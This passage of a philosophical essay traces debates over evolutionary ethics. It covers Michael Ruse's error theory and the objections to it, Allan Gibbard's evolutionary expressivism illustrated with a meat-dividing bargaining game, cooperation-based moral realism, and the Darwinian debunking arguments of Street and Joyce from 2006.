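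The tension may come partly from a disagreement between the two men. Ruse accepts David Hume's principle that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. In Sommers, *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, he says that Wilson violates the principle and sees nothing wrong in doing so. Wilson argued in his defence that physicists make at least as big a jump when they move from talk of molecules to talk of temperature and pressure. Ruse (2020), in *Building blocks of morality*, recalls that Wilson failed to see the charge of fallacy rather than rejecting it. Their joint article takes a middle course, granting that "is" and "ought" differ in meaning but denying that the distinction is "absolute".

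### Why a sense of duty

Ruse developed his own side of the argument in the 1986 article and, the same year, in the book *Taking Darwin Seriously*. He asks why selection would have produced a sense of duty when there are other ways to make animals cooperate. Ants cooperate by fixed instinct. They need no teaching and make few mistakes, but they can't adjust when circumstances change. An ant colony can survive losing some workers because producing more takes few resources. A human child takes years of care, so rigid instincts would be too risky for us.

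At the other extreme, we might have had brains powerful enough to calculate how much every act would benefit us. Such brains would take a lot of resources to grow and run, and they would often be too slow. A child in the path of a speeding bus would be dead before we had decided whether to help. A feeling that we ought to help is quick, and we can still act against it when we have a strong reason.

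David Lahti objects in *Parting with illusions in evolutionary ethics* (2003) that this leaves morality without a function, because people who already genuinely wish to help others will cooperate without believing in any obligation. Ruse's discussion of parents suggests an answer. Parents do much of what they do out of love, but he observes that they often have to push themselves, and they manage it because they think they should. He thinks child care would break down if it depended on kindly feelings alone. This is plausible, but it shows only that a sense of duty is useful, not that people must regard the duty as objective.

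Ruse thinks morality must seem objective to keep us cooperating. Unlike a dislike of spinach, "love little children" seems to bind people whatever they feel. When someone cheats us, we think they have done wrong, so we feel entitled to criticise and exclude them. If we felt that it was all subjective, he told Sommers, "of course we'd start to cheat". He takes the idea that we "objectify" our values from the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, and he holds that moral claims, by their meaning, claim to be objective. Since he also thinks no objective moral facts correspond to them, his view is an error theory.

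Yet Ruse does not want anyone to give up morality. Peter Woolcock objected in 1993 that the illusion would break down once people recognised it, leaving them no good reason to meet their obligations. Ruse replies that human nature is too strong for philosophy to override. Raskolnikov, in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, kills for gain but cannot escape his conscience, and Hume found that his sceptical doubts faded over dinner and backgammon. Ruse also compares morality to baseball. It is objectively true within the game that three strikes put a batter out, although nothing outside the game makes it true. But people cannot leave morality as they might leave baseball for cricket.

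This reply weakens his claim about cheating. If moral feeling survives the discovery that it has no foundation, then cooperation depends on how morality feels and perhaps not on what people believe about it. Ruse can say that few people make the discovery, and that those who do will forget it when someone robs them. Neither he nor Woolcock offers evidence on the empirical question of whether a whole society could make the discovery and keep cooperating.

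### The oncoming train

Ruse reports an objection from Nozick. We see a train bearing down on us and believe in it because of faculties that evolved, yet the train is real. On this view, our belief in wrongness could likewise have evolved without wrongness being an illusion.

Ruse has answered this in several ways. In 1986, using an apple instead of the train, he argued from the two worlds that moral beliefs would be the same with or without moral facts. In 2009 he preferred an analogy with spiritualism. During the First World War, bereaved parents went to mediums and received comforting messages from their dead sons. Once we explain the messages by grief and imagination, we don't go on to ask whether the son was really speaking, and Ruse thinks an evolutionary explanation of morality should satisfy us in the same way. But we have other grounds for distrusting mediums. Ruse mentions soldiers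 who were believed dead by their families but turned up alive in field hospitals. Any message from such a soldier's ghost was demonstrably false, and we have no comparable way to check moral beliefs.

Ruse answers most fully in a 2017 essay in The New Atlantis. He argues that any creature that fails to notice trains will die, whether it detects them by sight or by sonar like a bat, so evolution will lead every surviving creature to believe in trains, but it need not lead them all to "love your neighbour". He imagines people who believe they have a duty to hate their neighbours, but who treat them carefully because they know the hatred is mutual and felt as a duty on both sides. He calls this the Dulles system, after John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the early Cold War, who hated the communists and still got along with them. Such people would cooperate as selection requires,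 but with a morality nearly opposite to ours.

This is a better answer than the one from spiritualism, but it now rests on contingency rather than redundancy. Ruse also concedes that all evolutionary paths may lead to some general kind of cooperation, which a realist could claim is the part of morality we have detected. He replies that rules of cooperation are not yet a morality, since people could follow them from pure calculation, but he admits that a society of calculators might not be viable. If neither calculators nor haters could raise children or keep the peace for long, there may be fewer evolutionary paths than he thinks.

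### Rightness as a natural property

Some critics accepted Ruse's biology but drew the opposite conclusion. William Rottschaefer and David Martinsen proposed in 1990 that moral goodness is a natural property, which they explained in terms of human fitness. On their view, selection may have favoured our ancestors' moral feelings because those feelings responded to what really was right. If so, rightness helps to explain our beliefs about it, and the redundancy argument fails.

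The historian and philosopher Robert Richards had gone further in 1986 and tried to derive duties from evolution. He argued that because evolution has formed human beings to act for the good of the community, they ought to do so, in roughly the sense that thunder ought to follow lightning. The obvious difficulty is that this "ought" expresses only an expectation. We would be surprised if thunder did not follow lightning, but we blame a man who abandons his children.

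Richard Joyce defended Ruse against such attempts in "Darwinian Ethics and Error" (2000). He argued that to call an act morally required is to say that a person must do it whatever they want. On his view, someone who cares about neither fitness nor cooperation need not do an act just because it promotes one of them, so promoting fitness or cooperation cannot be what we mean by rightness. He did not rely on the naturalistic fallacy, Moore's name for the mistake of defining goodness in natural terms, because he thought it a distraction. Joyce concluded that an error theory is the more plausible outcome of the evolutionary account.

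The defence depends on its account of moral language. Someone who thinks that "wrong" means roughly "harmful to others" will find no error for evolution to explain. Ryan replies in this way in *Taking the 'Error' Out of Ruse's Error Theory*. He defines right acts as those that promote a person's most coherent set of moral values, and argues that people often have true beliefs about which acts these are. Evolution would then explain why we have our values without making our moral beliefs false. But this definition makes what is right depend on a person's values, which is not what realists want.

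Ruse's position has changed little. In a later article in *Zygon*, he wrote that after fifteen years of arguing for evolutionary ethics he still believed in it "very strongly", and in 2020 he was using Darwin's hive-bees to make the same case. He became more sympathetic to Richards, and no longer thought it silly to say that nature itself contains value, though he still rejected that view. He also came to think that Darwinians should admire vigour more, and meekness less, than Christians do.

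Joyce disagrees with Ruse about what to do about the error. Ruse thinks we cannot stop believing in morality for long. Joyce suggested in 2000 that we might stop believing in it and still use it, and developed the idea of morality as a "useful fiction" in *The Myth of Morality* (2001). People would let moral thoughts guide their decisions without asserting that those thoughts are true, and so would make no mistake. But Ruse's argument about cheating applies here too, since a person who regards a promise as part of a story may find it easier to break.

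## Gibbard's evolutionary account of norms, 1990, and the arguments of 2006

Ruse's error theory depends on the claim that moral judgments purport to state objective facts. Allan Gibbard, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, accepted much the same biology but rejected that claim. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he gave a theory of what people do when they call an act, a belief or a feeling "rational", using the word broadly to mean that it makes sense. He combined this theory with an evolutionary account of why humans make such judgments.

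### Accepting a norm

In Gibbard's first formulation, to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. Expressing a state of mind differs from reporting it. A woman who says that it is raining expresses a belief, but she is talking about the weather, not about her beliefs. Eriksson (1995), who reviewed the book in Swedish, gives the example of someone who says that people should think before they take revenge. The speaker is expressing his acceptance of norms that require thinking first, not describing his own psychology. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, quotes the theory's negative claim: "to call something rational is not to state a matter of fact".

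One reason for this view is that the facts seem to leave such questions open. In a later lecture, *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) imagined two people who agree on all the facts of empirical science but disagree with each other about Sidgwick's view that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not be ignorant of any natural fact, confused about a concept or illogical. Sidgwick would say that this person fails to see a self-evident truth, whereas on Gibbard's 1990 theory the two people accept conflicting norms.

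People can also act on norms they do not accept. Gibbard's example is the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, in which volunteers were told to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 volunteers gave the strongest shock, many of them in visible distress. Gibbard suggests that such a volunteer accepts a norm against hurting an innocent person but is "in the grip" of norms about being polite and doing one's part. Jonathan Birch notes, in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), that Gibbard thought dogs could also be in the grip of a norm, but only creatures with language could accept one.

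Gibbard defines acceptance by its effects, as "whatever psychic state, if any, gives rise to this syndrome of avowal and governance". Avowal is a disposition to speak up for the norm when people talk freely about what to do and press one another to be consistent. Governance is the influence that conclusions about absent situations have on what people do and feel when a similar situation arises. Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that the two always go together. A man may conclude that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax office and still have no motivation to do so. Gibbard could reply that acceptance usually affects conduct but need not always, just as fear usually makes people flee, though the more exceptions he allows, the more acceptance looks like ordinary belief.

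Gibbard holds that to call an act morally wrong is, roughly, to express norms under which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. So a person can feel guilty without having done wrong. Cobbe's man who accidentally causes a friend's death while trying to help him may well feel guilty. Someone who tells him that he did nothing wrong expresses norms under which his guilt makes no sense.

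Earlier expressivists had trouble explaining moral reasoning. Suppose killing is wrong, and if killing is wrong, then so is paying someone to kill. It follows that paying someone to kill is wrong. But a person can accept the second premise without disapproving of killing, so "wrong" seems to express disapproval only in the first. Gibbard's solution uses pairs (*w*, *n*), where *w* is a complete description of how the facts might be and *n* is a complete system of norms that classifies every act in *w* as required, permitted or wrong. A normative judgment rules out some of these pairs. The first premise rules out every pair in which killing is not wrong, and the second rules out every pair in which killing is wrong but paying for it is not. In every remaining pair, paying someone to kill is wrong.

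Eriksson and Sinnott-Armstrong both observe that a realist could adopt this logic unchanged. We could analyse causal judgments in the same way, as ruling out combinations of causal laws and events, and still think causes exist independently of us. Gibbard therefore needs some other reason to deny that normative judgments describe facts, and he looks for one in how such judgments evolved.

### Dividing ten units

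Gibbard's evolutionary story begins with bargaining problems, in which everybody can gain by cooperating but different ways of cooperating favour different people. Suppose, to use an example that is not Gibbard's own, that two hunters have to divide 10 units of meat. Each demands a whole number of units without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands total 10 or less, each hunter gets what he demanded; otherwise they fight and both get nothing. The table gives the first hunter's share and then the second's.

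| | Second demands 3 | Second demands 5 | Second demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First demands 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **First demands 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **First demands 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the second hunter demands 3, the first does best by demanding 7, since 8 would start a fight and 6 would waste a unit. If the first demands 7, the second can do no better than 3. Neither man gains by changing his demand alone, so the division 7–3 is stable. The same is true of 5–5, 3–7 and every other pair of demands that adds up to 10. The hunters can't choose among these pairs by self-interest alone. If both demand 7 they go hungry, and if both demand 3 they waste 4 units. A shared norm solves the problem, whether it is "equal shares" or "seven for the man who made the kill".

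Sometimes one division stands out without discussion, as equal shares might. The economist Thomas Schelling called such outcomes focal points, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* notes that they matter especially in games with many stable outcomes. But the hunters may disagree about what stands out. Without a norm, the man who gets 3 might also hold out for 5, put up with a few hungry days and hope that the other gives way. If he accepts the norm that whoever made the kill gets 7, he will feel guilty about trying this, and he will see from the other man's anger that it won't work.

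Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, reconstructs the next steps of Gibbard's story. Natural selection can settle a recurring bargaining problem on its own by producing a pattern of behaviour that no easily available mutation could improve on once everybody follows it. But this takes generations, and people in complex groups keep meeting new problems. Ancestors who could talk about a hunt before it happened, or a quarrel after it, could agree on a pattern much sooner. Their talk would be useful only if they tended to say which norms they accepted and then act on them, which is why Gibbard builds avowal and governance into acceptance. Eriksson adds that they had to be open enough to change their positions, since otherwise they would never reach agreement, but firm enough not to side with whoever spoke last, since then no agreement would last.

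Gibbard recognised that this is speculation. A game like the hunters' can explain why behaviour settles into a pattern, but explaining why anyone would come to think another division wrong is harder. Harms and Skyrms (2007) observe that evolutionary game theorists have focused on cooperative behaviour, while their critics in ethics have focused on the meaning of moral language. They name Gibbard as an exception who tried to combine the two.

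### What normative judgments are for

Gibbard says that one thing corresponds to another if it tends to vary systematically with it. A fuel gauge represents the level of petrol in the tank because somebody designed it to correspond to that level. In natural representation, selection takes the designer's place, so a natural representation is a state whose evolved function is to vary with some feature of the world. *Allan Gibbard Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1993), a critical notice of the book, quotes Gibbard's definition of a natural function: a system in an organism has the function of doing something if and only if it has some of its features because natural selection favoured its doing that thing. Sinclair gives the example of a honeybee's dance, which varies with the direction of nectar. Selection favoured bees that danced this way because their dances sent other bees to the nectar.

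Gibbard's argument about normative judgments then runs as follows:

1. A judgment naturally represents facts of some kind only if selection shaped the capacity behind it so that the judgment would vary with those facts.
2. Selection shaped our capacity for normative judgment because it coordinated what people did and felt.
3. People can coordinate by bringing their judgments into line with one another's, without bringing them into line with any normative fact.
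4. So we can explain why people make normative judgments without supposing that there are normative facts which they detect.

We can explain why the hunters benefited from accepting that the killer gets seven by saying only that both of them accepted it. Accepting equal shares would have avoided a fight equally well, and we don't have to say which division is just. Beliefs about cliffs, by contrast, were useful only because there were cliffs. In a passage that Sinclair quotes, Gibbard writes that the function of the mechanisms behind normative judgment is to coordinate what is in one head with what is in another, "not to put something in the head in correspondence with their subject matter". Harman had doubted that moral facts help to explain moral beliefs, and Gibbard supplies a rival explanation of those beliefs.

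Gibbard acknowledged that judgments might coordinate people by corresponding to some fact, as the bee's dance does. He said only that he had found no kind of fact that could plausibly have played this role among our ancestors.

Gibbard also did not conclude that morality is an illusion. An illusion misrepresents the world, but on his account normative judgments do not function to describe the world, so they are not mistaken if it contains no normative facts. When the hunters agree on equal shares, they settle what each will take and what would justify anger, and the absence of a fact about justice does not make their agreement false.

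The biology is compatible with both this view and Ruse's error theory. Ruse could accept Gibbard's whole story and add that selection coordinated our ancestors by making them believe in moral facts. Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, notes that Joyce made the related point in 2006 that even if selection favoured guidance by normative judgments, those judgments could still be beliefs. To reach expressivism, Gibbard has to connect what a judgment evolved to do with what it means.

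That connection can't be simple, because people can think about unicorns although no ancestor's thoughts varied with the presence of unicorns. They do it by combining simpler thoughts about horns and four-legged animals. Sinclair, who discusses this example, allows that thoughts about moral facts might also have simpler parts, but he finds it hard to see how any collection of non-moral descriptions could amount to the thought that one must not do something. If he is right, the evolutionary story gives expressivism an advantage but doesn't prove it.

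Error theorists can also point out that moral judgments seem to claim more than "I accept this norm". Gibbard agrees, and explains the difference with higher-order norms, which are norms about accepting other norms. A man who gives up alcohol as a personal commitment accepts a norm against drinking, but he also accepts that others may live by a different one. If he thought drinking irrational, he would accept a higher-order norm that requires everyone to accept the first. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that the man might regard the higher-order norm as a personal commitment too, and would then need a still higher one, and so on. Realists can say more simply that he thinks drinking is irrational whatever norms anyone accepts. This is closer to how people talk, but it means that ordinary speakers are in error unless there are facts about what is irrational that don't depend on the norms people accept.

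### Facts about cooperation

Gibbard's argument requires a clear line between facts and norms. Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, doubted that Gibbard could draw one, because we use concepts such as "good" and "reason for action" both to explain what people do and to evaluate it.

Sinclair thinks Gibbard gave up too soon on finding facts for normative judgments to represent. He imagines a group that wants to agree quickly about sex and decides to condemn whatever Anna condemns. Anna condemns all of it. The group is now perfectly coordinated, but its members are frustrated and their numbers collapse. Selection would instead have favoured coordination that benefited the people involved, and judgments could produce such coordination only if they were somewhat sensitive to which patterns of behaviour were beneficial. Sinclair compares moral judgments to a hen's food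 call, which both indicates food and brings the chicks to it. He suggests that judging an act wrong both indicates that the act belongs to a mutually harmful pattern and directs people to stop.

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) defend a form of realism on similar grounds. They identify moral facts with facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. On their view, a moral maxim is true, roughly, if it belongs to a nearly optimal set of norms, one that would produce large and stable gains from cooperation if people adopted it. Whether a set of norms would do this does not depend on anyone's opinion. People who recognised what made cooperation work could gain from it, so selection partly favoured moral thinking that tracked such facts. If so, the redundancy argument fails, as it would on Rottschaefer and Martinsen's view.

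They call this a partial vindication of morality. They compare morality to folk astronomy, which guided people's actions well even though their general beliefs about the heavens were badly mistaken. They concede that some norms merely coordinate behavior, as conventions about the meanings of words do, and that others may serve to distinguish one group from another. They admit that the more of morality works in these ways, the more plausible views like Gibbard's become. But they reject Ruse's idea that morality depends on an illusion, arguing that people who partly understand what morality is for go on being moral.

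The hunters' game gives both sides some support. Any shared norm prevents the fight, as Gibbard's account predicts. But if a man who always gets 3 will eventually join another band, equal shares will keep the partnership going longer, and people's norms might come to reflect that.

Gibbard can accept much of this. According to Eriksson, Gibbard allowed that normative judgments may represent some facts, such as the fact that a judgment promotes consensus, but denied that these facts are what the judgments mean. If a town cooperates profitably and peacefully by keeping a small minority in servitude, someone can grant that the arrangement is stable and productive and still call it wrong without contradicting himself. Sinclair likewise thinks that a person who understands all the words could accept that murder belongs to a mutually harmful pattern without accepting that it is wrong.

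Sterelny and Fraser could reply that "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning too, yet water is H2O. They could also say that the town fails their test, because they require the gains from cooperation to be "appropriately distributed". But if "appropriately" means only "in a way that keeps people cooperating", the town may pass. If it means "fairly", they have used a moral notion to say what the moral facts are. Gibbard could add that anyone who makes stable cooperation the standard of right and wrong has already accepted a norm. This is a good answer to the claim that moral facts are facts about cooperation, but it is weaker against the historical claim that moral beliefs partly tracked such facts. If the historical claim is true, there were facts of the sort Gibbard said he could not find.

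### Street and Joyce in 2006

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued that realists cannot explain how natural selection, which has greatly influenced our values, relates to truths about value that are independent of all our attitudes. If realists say there is no relation, then selection shaped our values without regard to those truths, and most of our value judgments are probably wrong. Reflection can't correct these judgments, because it only tests some of them against others. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks hers is better. On her hypothesis, judging that one should return favours helped our ancestors because it led them to return favours, whether or not the judgment was true. She concluded that value depends on our attitudes, not that it is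 an illusion.

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Joyce argued that moral beliefs lack justification if evolution explains them without assuming that any are true. Similarly, a man who learns that he believes Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because someone slipped him a pill should stop trusting the belief until he finds evidence, even though Napoleon did lose. Joyce's argument shows at most that moral judgments are unjustified, whereas in 2000 he had argued that they are untrue.

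Street acknowledges Gibbard's influence. She quotes his remark that his arguments "should be read as having a conditional form", because they depend on speculative psychology, and attaches a similar caveat to her own. Her notes describe his account of the biological function of normative judgments as closely related to her own hypothesis, and cite him again on why that hypothesis needs no truths about value. She took the term "tracking" from Nozick, whom Ruse and Wilson had answered in 1986. She also imagines human beings who had evolved more like lions, bonobos or social insects. The insects resemble Darwin's hive-bees, but she does not cite Darwin, Ruse, E. O. Wilson or Harman. Joyce had closer ties to the older dispute. He had defended Ruse in 2000, and his book discusses Cobbe's quarrel with Darwin.
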